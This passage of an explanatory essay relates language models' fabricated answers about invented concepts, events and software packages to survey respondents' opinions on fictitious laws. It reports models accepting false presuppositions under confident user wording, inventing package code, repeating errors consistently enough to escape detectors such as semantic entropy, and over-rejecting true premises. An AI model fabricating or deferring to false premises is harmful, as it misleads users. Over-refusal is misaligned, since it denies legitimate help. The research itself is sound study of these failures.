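Blind guessing would match the marked answer 25 percent of the time. The models matched it on 54 percent of the direct questions they answered and 86 percent of the context questions. Converse's black-and-white model gives a sense of how far this is from chance. If some questions have an answer that every model would choose and the rest get random guesses, the first kind must make up about 39 percent of the direct questions and 81 percent of the context questions. (For the direct questions, 39 percent plus a quarter of the other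 61 percent comes to 54 percent.)

The models could agree more often than chance because they share a sense of which option looks like the right answer in a test, rather than an idea of the Peterson interaction. In most models' context questions, the marked answer was the longest option more than half the time. When the researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves, they got 35 percent of the direct questions and 55 percent of the context questions right, so the wording evidently contained clues to the marked answer. But every model scored higher than the researchers, and picking the longest option would not have matched the models' scores.

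Zhou and colleagues also removed the options and asked four GPT models to answer in their own words. The answers still tended to resemble the question writer's options, more so for context questions. This is evidence of shared content, but it is not very precise, because the scoring gave half marks for resembling one of the wrong options.

The concepts were probably not in the training data, since web searches for more than 90 percent of them found nothing relevant. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored at or barely above chance. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that had not yet been trained as chatbots did about as well as the chatbot versions, so chat training cannot be what produces the agreement. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that recent models learn from largely overlapping text and therefore extend that text in similar ways.

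This resembles how people impute meaning to fictitious issues. A physics question with an unfamiliar name still contains a lot of ordinary physics, and models with similar training make similar guesses from it. Models also agreed more when the question writer had produced more text. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its later answers more often than its earlier ones, and they matched its answers to longer questions more often than to shorter ones.

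Refusals were less common on context questions too. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44 percent of the direct questions but 87 percent of the context questions, and most of the other models answered nearly every question. Yet when Zhou and colleagues showed models the invented paragraphs and asked whether the concepts were real, they often said no. When a context question included a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist, the models were much less likely to choose it. A model can therefore identify a concept as fictional in one setting and answer a question about it in another.

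### Asking the same question many times

Converse looked for people without real opinions by interviewing the same people three times. An experimenter can test a model in a similar way by asking about one invented item many times, each time in a new session. The experimenter has to leave some randomness in how the model selects each word, because without it the model will usually repeat its answer to any question. The experimenter then sets aside the abstentions and groups the remaining replies by meaning. If 16 sessions put the invented Delta Air train crash in 16 different towns, the model is picking the location almost at random. If all 16 say North Tarrytown, something in the name or the question reliably leads the model to that answer.

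Abstentions need to be excluded when measuring consistency because repeated refusals also count as consistent. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a study of what models say about North Korea, gave Google's Gemini a consistency score of 0.92, but much of that consistency came from Gemini refusing to answer 40 percent of the time. Across the models and languages in the study, consistency was not strongly correlated with accuracy.

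In *Shared Imagination*, each model also answered its own questions in new sessions, which provides a small version of the repeat test on invented items. On direct questions, the models chose the answer they had originally marked about 57 percent of the time on average, with a range of 49 to 72 percent. On context questions, the average was about 87 percent, even though the paragraph containing the answer appeared only in the earlier session. These averages are barely higher than those for all pairs of models, so most of the answers a model repeats about an invented concept seem to be ones that other models would choose too. However, having four options makes repetition easier than it would be in an open question, and each model repeated each of its own questions only once.

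Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ran a fuller repeat test, but on real trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's usual answer was wrong, they generated 15 more with some randomness. They called the error *self-consistent* only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Some self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in the training text. A newly invented name has no misconceptions attached to it, so the rates from real questions may not carry over.

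Repeating a question also helps to separate confident fabrications from hesitant ones, which can look alike in a single reply. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by whether the model has the correct information and how certain it is of its answer. No correct information exists about an invented item, so those errors differ only in certainty. A model that gives the same definition in every session is probably making a confident guess, while one that gives a new definition each time is closer to the survey respondents Converse described as answering as if by coin toss.

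### Why consistent fabrications are hard to detect

Many tools for catching false answers assume that a model will contradict itself when it is making something up. One of the best known, *semantic entropy*, groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum covers all the groups. Sixteen answers with 16 different meanings give an entropy of about 2.8 (using natural logarithms), which the tool treats as a warning. Sixteen answers with the same meaning give zero. A fact that the model has learned well also gives zero, so the tool can't distinguish it from a fabrication that the model repeats every time.

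To measure how much this matters, Tan and colleagues calculated the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, depending on the model and the questions, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little between runs and so look more suspicious than an error that never varies.

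Detectors that use the model's internal numbers did better, but they too were less accurate on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one such detector scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by feeding the first model's answer to a second model and combining readings from inside both. With a detector trained on trivia questions and tested on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, this raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.82. They had expected an improvement because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

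The 9.6 percent figure and the 86 percent agreement in *Shared Imagination* measure different things. Models choosing among four options will often agree by luck, while an open question has so many possible wrong answers that even 9.6 percent is probably well above chance. Tan and colleagues also used real questions, so one model may know an answer that the other doesn't, which can't happen with an invented item. If the item's name strongly suggests a meaning, a second model may well make the same guess as the first, and its agreement would be poor evidence that the thing exists.

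## Questions that presume the thing exists

The models that answered quiz questions about made-up concepts often recognised the concepts as fictional when researchers asked them directly. Asking which particles take part in the Peterson interaction implies that the interaction exists, while asking "Is this concept real?" does not.

Linguists call this kind of assumption a *presupposition*. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, explain it with the question "How old is the king of France?" France has no king, so any age is wrong, and a helpful listener who knows this will object to the question. A listener who isn't sure may come to believe from the question that France has a king, which linguists call *accommodation*.

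A single word can introduce a presupposition. As Loftus (1975) notes, people use "the" when they assume that an object exists, so "Did you see the broken headlight?" presupposes a broken headlight and "Did you see a broken headlight?" doesn't. Verbs such as "discover" presuppose that the statement following them is true, so even someone who answers "no" to "Did voters discover that the party wants to leave the euro?" seems to accept that the party wants to leave.

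### A ladder of wordings

Suppose that X is an invented research institute. A tester could ask about it in at least four ways, each of which assumes more than the one before:

1. "Does X exist?" leaves the matter open.
2. "What is X?" suggests that there is something to describe, although people also ask this about a name they have merely come across.
3. "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists and that somebody founded it.
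4. "Why did X fail?" presupposes that X existed and that it failed.

When X does not exist, "no" is a complete and correct answer to "Does X exist?" But "When was X founded?" has no correct date, so a model can respond well only by challenging the assumption that X exists, which the user never stated.

The classic survey items are among the questions that most strongly presume the thing exists. Bishop's question about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975 presupposes a law that passed in 1975 and is still in force. Items that begin "Congress has been considering the X Act" go further, because they state that the act is real before asking for an opinion, as the British interviewers did with their two bills. The British survey had no version that asked whether the bills existed. Some people who took a side might have doubted it if asked, but the results can't show how many.

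### PhantomBench's results by wording

PhantomBench allows this comparison for language models. Jung and Gonen assembled 36,901 invented technical terms and 25,510 invented names of events, places and creative works, and wrote questions about their existence, meaning, date and place. For an event, the existence question might be "Is 'X' a real event?" and the date question might be "When did the event 'X' take place?" An answer to an existence question counts as a fabrication if it treats the thing as real.

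Six small models answered questions about the whole collection. On average they fabricated answers to 16.2 percent of questions about existence, 33.4 percent about meaning, 22.0 percent about dates and 28.7 percent about places. Existence questions drew the least fabrication, but the rate did not rise steadily with how much a question presumes. Questions about dates presume more than questions about meaning, yet they again drew fewer made-up answers. The fabrication rate therefore seems to depend on both how much the question presumes and how easily the model can produce an answer.

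Gemma 3 12B also has a large effect on these averages. It accepted 46.5 percent of the invented names as real when asked about their existence and made up a meaning for 86.7 percent. Without it, the averages are about 10 percent for existence, 23 percent for meaning, 11 percent for dates and 18 percent for places, so the rates for dates and existence are nearly equal. Llama 3.1 8B reversed the expected pattern, accepting 10.0 percent of the names as real but making up dates for only 1.4 percent.

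Jung and Gonen tried three further kinds of question on a subset of 1,060 terms:

- *etymology*, such as "Why was the name 'X' chosen for this concept?"
- *application*, such as "What problem was 'X' specifically designed to solve?"
- *relation*, such as "What is the fundamental difference between 'X' and its predecessor?"

Models did worse on these questions than on those about dates and places. One possible reason is that these questions, like questions about meaning, leave more room for plausible answers. Another is that some of them presume more. The last example presumes both that the concept exists and that it had an earlier version. The results can't separate these two explanations.

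Jung and Gonen also used another subset, containing 1,200 invented events, places and creative works, to test larger models, Google's commercial Gemini models, and *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the fabrication rates in percent for some of these models, with Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
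| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

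Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much worse than the 8-billion one on every question except the one about existence, though the two also come from different releases.

The reasoning models had the widest gaps. GPT-OSS 20B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, rarely accepted an invented name when asked whether it was real, but supplied a place for four out of five. That rate fell to 67.5 percent when Jung and Gonen raised the model's reasoning setting from low to medium. However, the model finished about half of its answers at the medium setting, and the figure covers only those. The unfinished answers might have supplied places at a different rate, so the drop is weak evidence that more reasoning helps.

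### Users who sound more certain

PhantomBench varies what the question asks for and how much it presumes at the same time. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) instead keeps each claim fixed and makes the user sound increasingly convinced of it. It uses about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge that were already labelled true, false or mixed, rather than claims about invented entities, so a model could in principle know the right answer. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile.

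Each claim appeared at five levels, from a neutral request to check it to a demand for a report confirming it. Another language model judged a response accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one. The table shows the average accuracy of the study's six models, in percent. "Off" includes GPT-5 Mini's minimal reasoning setting, and "on" means medium reasoning for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 20B.

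| Level | Typical wording | False claims, off | False claims, on | All claims, off | All claims, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: neutral | "Can you verify whether ..." | 77 | 81 | 71 | 74 |
| 1: mild | "It has come to my attention that ..." | 67 | 73 | 71 | 74 |
| 2: unequivocal | "It is widely accepted that ..." | 65 | 70 | 69 | 73 |
| 3: writing request | "Could you help me write ..." | 51 | 62 | 64 | 70 |
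| 4: writing demand | "Compile a comprehensive report ..." | 43 | 53 | 63 | 68 |

Reasoning improved average accuracy at every level, but accuracy on false claims still fell by about 28 points between the neutral wording and the demand. Even with reasoning on, models failed to challenge between 37 percent (GPT-5 Mini) and 70 percent (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims at the top level. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with reasoning on writing requests about false claims, getting 68 percent right with it and 74 percent without it.

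The columns for all claims hide much of the effect, because accuracy on true claims rose as the user became more certain. Without reasoning, it rose from an average of 65 percent at the neutral level to 85 percent when the user was most certain. The models agreed more often whether the claim was true or false, and agreeing with a true claim counts as a correct answer.

The top two levels also change the task. Someone who asks for an essay supporting a claim may want a one-sided essay, so a model that writes one has not necessarily accepted the claim. The first three levels test presupposition more fairly, and the effect there is smaller. Accuracy on false claims fell from 77 to 65 percent without reasoning and from 81 to 70 percent with it.

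Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57 percent of the responses, the model expressed uncertainty somewhere in its written reasoning. In most of those cases, it then introduced small errors while gathering evidence, built on them and reached a confident conclusion. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often uncertainty leads a model to a correct objection.

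### Routine requests for impossible code

A request can also make a thing's existence seem settled by looking like ordinary work. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 downloadable models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a software package that did not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. In one request, a fictional user with a deadline needed "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, replied with an installation command, sample code and a security tip.

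A program placed each request in one of ten framings. When the user wanted a short example "for our internal docs", 64 percent of the responses contained made-up code or claims. The rate was 44 percent for requests that began "Quick question, how do I" and 43 percent for requests from someone learning the language. Dasu and colleagues put the gap between the documentation framing and these two question framings at 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 34.

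Pressure on the model does not seem to explain the difference. Requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a senior colleague fell in between, at 52 and 56 percent. Dasu and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the task sounds already approved or still open to question. This explanation differs slightly from the ladder, because "Quick question, how do I use package X?" presupposes the package just as much as the documentation request does.

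The comparison is weaker than a split-ballot experiment because each request appeared in only one framing. Only 23 requests had the documentation framing, and these may have been harder to recognise as impossible than the 62 in the two question-style framings. Adjusting for the average rate in each category of request didn't change the order of the framings, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing all 270 requests in all ten framings would separate the effect of the framing from differences between the requests.

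### Doubts that models do not apply

GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4.7 percent of the invented events, places and works as real when asked whether they existed, but supplied a place for 80.4 percent when the question presumed they did. Because both sets of questions covered the same names, these figures show the minimum share that the model treated inconsistently. If a model fabricates on a share *e* of the existence questions and a share *p* of the presuming questions, it doubts at least *p* − *e* of the names when asked whether they exist but accepts them when the question presumes they do. Here, *p* − *e* is about 76 percent.

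So for most of these names, the model could question whether the thing existed but did not do so unprompted. Repeating the same question would also change some answers, but those random changes would go in both directions and would not produce such a large gap.

Lachenmaier and colleagues found a similar gap for real facts when they asked three models from 2024 about the policies of German political parties. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 77 percent of the direct questions correctly. When a question presupposed the opposite of a party's real position, however, it rejected the false assumption in only 38 percent of its replies. Lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a policy correctly, it rejected the false assumption in all three replies only 53 percent of the time.

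Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, suggests that models check a question mainly when it lacks the information they need to answer it. In one test, a maths problem lacked a fact, and the user either asked for that fact or stated a made-up value for it. Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, pointed out the missing information 87 percent of the time when the user asked for it and 49 percent when the user stated it. On questions about encyclopedia passages, the rate fell from 95 to 53 percent. Two Qwen models showed smaller drops on the maths problems. They pointed out nearly every gap in the passages under both wordings, so their passage results provide little evidence about the effect of wording.

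In another of Madiraju's examples, Jones has 14 items to sell and the problem gives no price. When the user added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When the user said instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the model calculated $42 and did not mention that the original problem gave no price.

Madiraju concedes that going along with a stated premise can be reasonable. It is normal in conversation, and someone who says "given that each costs $3" may just want to know what follows. That defence works less well for an invented institute, because a made-up founding date doesn't follow from anything the user said. "If each costs $3, the total is $42" is true whatever the real price.

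A better defence of going along with presuppositions in general is that most of them are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, checked 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and judged that only about 13 contained a false presupposition. A model that challenged every assumption would annoy most of its users. Every name in PhantomBench is invented, so the benchmark rewards suspicion that would often be misplaced in ordinary use.

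A model that says "no" to most things will do well on invented names even if it can't tell them from real ones. Wang and colleagues found signs of this tendency when they asked models whether the assumptions behind questions were true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple encyclopedia facts, rejecting 277 of 300 false assumptions and accepting 222 of 300 true ones, while several smaller models accepted fewer than a third of the true ones when they had no reference material. The existence question therefore needs to be asked about real names as well as invented ones before a "no" can be taken as evidence that a model recognizes a name as invented.

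This also makes it less promising to have coding tools ask whether a task is possible before asking for the code. Dasu and colleagues suggest this because 19 percent of the fabrications in their study came with a warning that the model then ignored. But a model that says no too often would block many valid requests. Madiraju tried a related fix by telling Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and it correctly rejected fewer of the contradictory questions. That was one prompt on one small model, so other versions may work better.

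### Testing each item in several wordings

Since wording changes the results this much, a test should ask about each invented item in several wordings and report both the rate for each wording and the gap between the rates. Changing the wording can even reverse the ranking of two models. On existence questions about the invented events, places and works, GPT-OSS 20B had a fabrication rate of 4.7 percent and Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7.4 percent. On questions about places, GPT-OSS's rate was more than 20 times as high as Llama's. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash had almost identical results on existence questions, but 3.6 Flash made up a meaning for 31 percent of the names and 3.5 Flash for 19 percent.

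Jung and Gonen report that MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3, fabricated on 47 percent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 percent for the general model. BioMistral 7B, a biomedical version of Mistral, fabricated more often than its general model, on 76 percent of questions compared with 67 percent. These figures average all four basic question types, so they don't show whether medical training changed what the models accept as real or only how readily they go along with a question.

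Each item needs at least three questions, each in a separate conversation: one that asks whether the item exists, one that asks what it means, and one that asks for a detail as if it exists. Recording the answers item by item shows which names the model doubted when asked whether they existed but accepted otherwise. The overall rates give only a lower limit on the number of such names.

"Does X exist?" and "When was X founded?" differ in two ways, because the second both presupposes that X exists and asks for a date. A closer comparison would be between "When was X founded?" and "Is there an institute called X, and if so, when was it founded?" Both ask for a date, but only the first presupposes that the institute exists. If the model makes up a date only in reply to the first, the difficulty of inventing one can't explain the difference.

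## Offering "don't know": filters, middle options and scoring rules

A question such as "When was X founded?" doesn't indicate that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Survey researchers can indicate this with a *filter*, wording that explicitly offers "no opinion" or "don't know". A *full filter* is a separate question asked first, such as "Do you have an opinion on this or not?", and the interviewer asks the main question only of people who say yes. A *quasi-filter* includes "no opinion" among the answers to the main question. Full filters usually produce more "no opinion" answers than quasi-filters, and the number rises further when the wording is more demanding, for instance when it asks whether people have thought much about the issue.

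### From a third to a tenth

Schuman and Presser asked people whether they favoured or opposed obscure bills. One question began "Congress has been considering the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978". For a random half of the sample, the question ended with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" (quoted in Smith's *Educated Don't Knows*). Between 26 and 31 percent took a side without this ending, depending on the bill, compared with about 10 percent with it. Bishop and his colleagues found a similar drop in Cincinnati in 1980, where offering "no opinion" cut the share who gave a view on the Public Affairs Act from 33 percent to about 10 percent.

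So about two-thirds of the pseudo-opinions depended on respondents having no easy way to decline. Pressure to answer is a poorer explanation for the tenth of respondents who still gave an opinion, because they had just heard that they needn't have one. Some of them had probably given the fictitious issue a meaning of their own, and so would not have thought the offer of "no opinion" applied to them.

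Filters also reduce the number of people who answer questions about real issues. In his earlier review, Smith reports that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, respondents placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When "don't know" wasn't mentioned, 4.7 percent gave that answer, compared with 22.4 percent when interviewers offered it. Across eleven experiments between 1964 and 1991, the average was lower, with filters attracting about 16 percent of respondents.

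These shifts are about as large as the one on the two obscure bills. Either ordinary polls contain nearly as many pseudo-opinions as polls about obscure bills, or filters also remove people who have real views.

### What interviewers do with a "don't know"

Interviewers can add to the pressure to answer that comes from a question's wording. Survey organisations have commonly trained them to try to get past a "don't know" by repeating the question, pausing, or reassuring the person that any general impression will do. Someone who hears the same question again may reasonably conclude that "don't know" was not an acceptable answer.

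Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran and then repeated a split-ballot experiment with three invented public issues. They concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because of pressure from how the question is asked and how the interviewer handles a "don't know". A figure for pseudo-opinions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what interviewers did when respondents declined to give an opinion.

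Bishop and colleagues also tested whether the people who gave opinions were especially reluctant to admit ignorance. They used one item from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people want to appear in a good light, and found little or no relationship. A single item is weak evidence about personality, but the result fits the idea that the pressure to answer comes mostly from the interview.

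### The education gap that reversed

On ordinary survey questions, people who did not finish high school say "don't know" two to three times as often as people with a college education. Smith found little or no gap on questions about people's own lives, a modest one on much-discussed subjects such as the death penalty, and a larger one on foreign affairs. But when interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, the less educated were *more* likely than the better educated to give an opinion on the two obscure bills and on the Public Affairs Act. This reversed the usual gap, which Smith's pattern suggests should be widest for a law that nobody has heard of.

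Difficulty alone does not seem to cause this reversal. Schuman and Presser also asked whether Portugal's new military government was trying to move towards democracy, a very hard question for most Americans but one about a real subject. The less educated still said "don't know" more often, by 16 points without a filter and 14 points with one. The reversal appears only when the subject is so obscure that education gives people no information about it.

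Smith suggests that less educated respondents may have been more confused about what the issue was, more willing to guess at a meaning, or under more pressure to hide their ignorance of a law they thought was real. He favours the last explanation, and the filtered questions give it some support. When "no opinion" was offered, the education gap shrank to 1.6 percentage points on the Monetary Control Act, 0.1 on the Agricultural Trade Act and 1.2 on the Public Affairs Act. If less educated people had mainly been more willing to guess at a meaning, many of them would presumably have kept guessing. However, so few people give an opinion when a filter is used that the gap has to be smaller, whatever its cause.

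Black respondents were also more likely than white respondents to give opinions on these laws, but this difference too was no longer significant when interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer. Bishop speculated that some black respondents had been unwilling to admit ignorance to a white interviewer.

The filtered figures suggest that less educated Americans were more affected by pressure the researcher had created to give an opinion. A researcher with only the unfiltered figures might have concluded that this group was more opinionated. A comparison of two language models on invented items therefore needs at least one version of the question that makes it easy to decline.

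### Real opinions behind a "don't know"

The strongest evidence against filters is that many people who use them are torn about the issue rather than ignorant of it. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites in his review, interviewers classified each "don't know" as it came up and judged 45 percent to be *ambivalent*, meaning that the person had thought about the matter but could not choose. The American election survey of 1956 had separate answers for "no opinion" and "not sure, it depends". About 60 percent of those who took no side had no opinion, and 34 percent were unsure. In 1960, with a more explicit filter, the figures were 53 and 41 percent.

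Smith notes that people also say "don't know" to keep their views private, avoid giving offence, end the interview sooner, or gain a few seconds to think. Someone with an unpopular opinion may use it as a compromise between telling the truth and lying. A filter makes it easier to say "don't know" for any of these reasons. Less educated people choose "no opinion" more often on most real issues, so an analysis that excludes everyone who chose it will under-represent them.

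Jon Krosnick and colleagues made the best-known case against filters in 2002, using face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. They found that offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. If filters mainly removed people who were answering at random, the remaining answers should have been better. Krosnick's explanation is *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. Saying "don't know" lets people avoid the effort of working out what they think about a policy. Many survey organisations stopped offering the option because of this work.

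Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran an online experiment on 4,810 Americans. Respondents got eight questions about real policies and had permission to skip any of them, though the questions themselves did not repeat this. Only half the sample saw a "don't know" option. In that half, 15 percent of the responses were "don't know" or a skipped question. In the other half, people skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05 percent.

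The effect varied widely by subject. On the federal estate tax, 38.5 percent chose "don't know", compared with roughly 6 to 13 percent on six of the other issues, including abortion and the minimum wage. People who had the option and still took a side were also surer of their answers, most of all on the estate tax. One participant answered "don't know" about that tax, later got the same question without the option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

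Overall, the balance between support and opposition among those who took a side moved by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The change was much larger among people who knew least about politics. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, as they would if many were guessing. With the option, only 39 percent of those who took a side wanted to keep it. On three of the eight issues, the least informed did not shift as Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted, so random guessing is at best a partial explanation.

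Krosnick may therefore be right about issues that people know well, where a filter mostly loses real answers, but wrong about obscure ones. His objection doesn't apply to an invented law, because nobody has a genuine view of it. It does apply once a test also includes real items, which a test of language models needs.

### People who hide in the middle

Many surveys offer "neither support nor oppose" but not "don't know". Sturgis and Smith did this when asking about their two British bills, and suspected that many people who chose the middle had no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* tested this suspicion on real but little-discussed subjects. In 2008, interviewers asked each of about 3,100 British adults one question, on the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or the dangers of genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who answered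 "neither" why they had chosen it.

Most people who chose the middle option had no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* coded the explanations that some of them gave in their own words, and found that 79 percent had no opinion on the European Commission, 84 percent on nanotechnology and 69 percent on modified food. Only 18, 13 and 26 percent, respectively, held a middle view. These hidden "don't knows" were more common among people who said they were interested in politics or science, although the difference was not quite significant for nanotechnology. If laziness explained these answers, they should have been less common among interested people. The pattern also matches the British result that people interested in politics were more likely to take sides on bills that did not exist.

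When the researchers added "don't know" to the card for a new sample, the number of people choosing the middle option, "neither", did not change. In the question about the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose by 7 points, but the increase came entirely from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. People who wanted to avoid looking ignorant apparently still preferred "neither".

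A middle option thus works as a weak filter, because people without an opinion can choose it but are then recorded as neutral. In a survey of 663 adults in North Carolina, Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, found that 51 percent were "neutral" on joining more regional trade agreements, as were about three-quarters of those who never thought about trade. Opponents slightly outnumbered supporters at first, but after the neutral respondents were pressed to choose a side, a majority of the whole sample was in favour.

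The middle option may also help explain why education made no difference in Britain. In the American election surveys, less educated people more often said they had no opinion, while better educated people more often chose the midpoint. The British survey let all respondents avoid taking sides on the two bills, so less educated people may have felt less pressure to invent a view than their counterparts in Cincinnati. The survey can't confirm this because it had no version without the middle option.

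A language model gives the equivalent of a middle answer when it declines to provide a detail, such as a date, but still treats the invented thing as real. A tester can easily adapt the follow-up used in Britain by asking the model whether its reply meant that the date is unknown or that it has no information about the concept.

### Three ways to let a model decline

Researchers can vary how easy it is for a model to decline, much as they can for a person. In a *forced choice*, the model has to pick from a list of answers that does not include "I don't know". An explicit option adds that answer to the list, like a quasi-filter. A developer can also use a *system instruction*, which is text placed before the conversation, to tell the model that it may decline when it is unsure. Most open questions to chatbots include none of these features, so the model can decline but nothing suggests that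 it should. Respondents who could skip questions in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey were in a similar position.

PhantomBench's questions don't offer an explicit way to say "don't know" either, so its fabrication rates are comparable to the third of Cincinnati respondents who gave an opinion without a filter, not the tenth who gave one with a filter. Only testing can show how far those rates would fall if the questions offered one. The survey results can't predict the size of the drop, because filters relieve people's embarrassment about not knowing, and a model has no such embarrassment.

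Models can refuse to answer even forced-choice questions, as Claude 3 Opus did many times in the *Shared Imagination* experiment. Adding an option does not guarantee that models will use it either, since they often passed over the extra answer saying that the concept did not exist. Choosing that answer meant asserting that the concept was not real, which is a stronger claim than "I don't know."

The broadest evidence on instructions comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including questions that nobody can answer, some with missing information, and some with false premises. A carefully written system instruction made models abstain more often, but they still answered many questions they should have declined. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention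 by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Jung and Gonen note that this agrees with the high fabrication rates of the reasoning models on PhantomBench. The 24 percent figure covers many kinds of unanswerable question, so it does not measure how much reasoning training changes answers about invented names.

An instruction to abstain may also lead a model to decline questions it could have answered, which corresponds to Krosnick's complaint about filters. Madiraju's small model had a similar problem, losing accuracy on answerable questions when told to sort them first.

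The same trade-off appears among models given no special instruction. Jung and Gonen asked eight models about invented concepts and about common ones, whose names occurred at least 500 times in their reference collection. Most of the models abstained far more on the invented names. But the three that did best on those names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the others on common ones. Part of their success probably comes from a general reluctance to answer.

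However, some of those refusals on real concepts were reasonable. A larger share of them were replies that accepted the concept as real but declined to give the requested detail, often because it did not seem to apply. For example, it makes little sense to ask where nuclear chemistry took place. A refusal on a real item can result from a bad question as well as an overcautious model, just as "don't know" in a survey can come from someone who understands the issue.

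To learn what an instruction does, a tester has to measure responses to both real and invented items, with and without it. Suppose that permission to abstain cuts a model's fabrication rate from 40 to 10 percent. If the share of real items it answers falls only from 90 to 87 percent, the model could already distinguish many of the invented names from real ones, and the instruction led it to abstain on them. If that share falls from 90 to 60 percent, the instruction has mostly made the model answer less often, whether or not the item is real. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates sensitivity, which is how well the model distinguishes real items from invented ones, from criterion, which is how readily it answers.

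The wording of the permission to say "don't know" deserves the same attention as the wording of a survey filter. "Answer only if you are certain" sets a higher bar for answering than "You may say that you don't know." A tester could also imitate a full filter by asking "Have you come across X?" before asking when X was founded. Both questions would have to be in the same conversation, unlike the separate conversations recommended for comparing wordings, so that the model's first answer could influence its second. A tester who responds to a refusal with "Just give me your best guess" is doing what interviewers did when they repeated the question.

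### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise them.

The argument takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and let *k* be the number of points it loses for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

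*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

and the score for "I don't know" is zero. If errors cost nothing, *k* is zero and the expected score is simply *p*. Answering then beats declining whenever there is any chance at all of being right.

Now suppose that the people running the test want an answer only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*. They can achieve this by setting the penalty at

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

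Putting this into the first formula gives an expected score of (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive when *p* is greater than *t*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is smaller. A model that maximises its expected score will therefore answer when *p* is above the threshold and decline when it is below.

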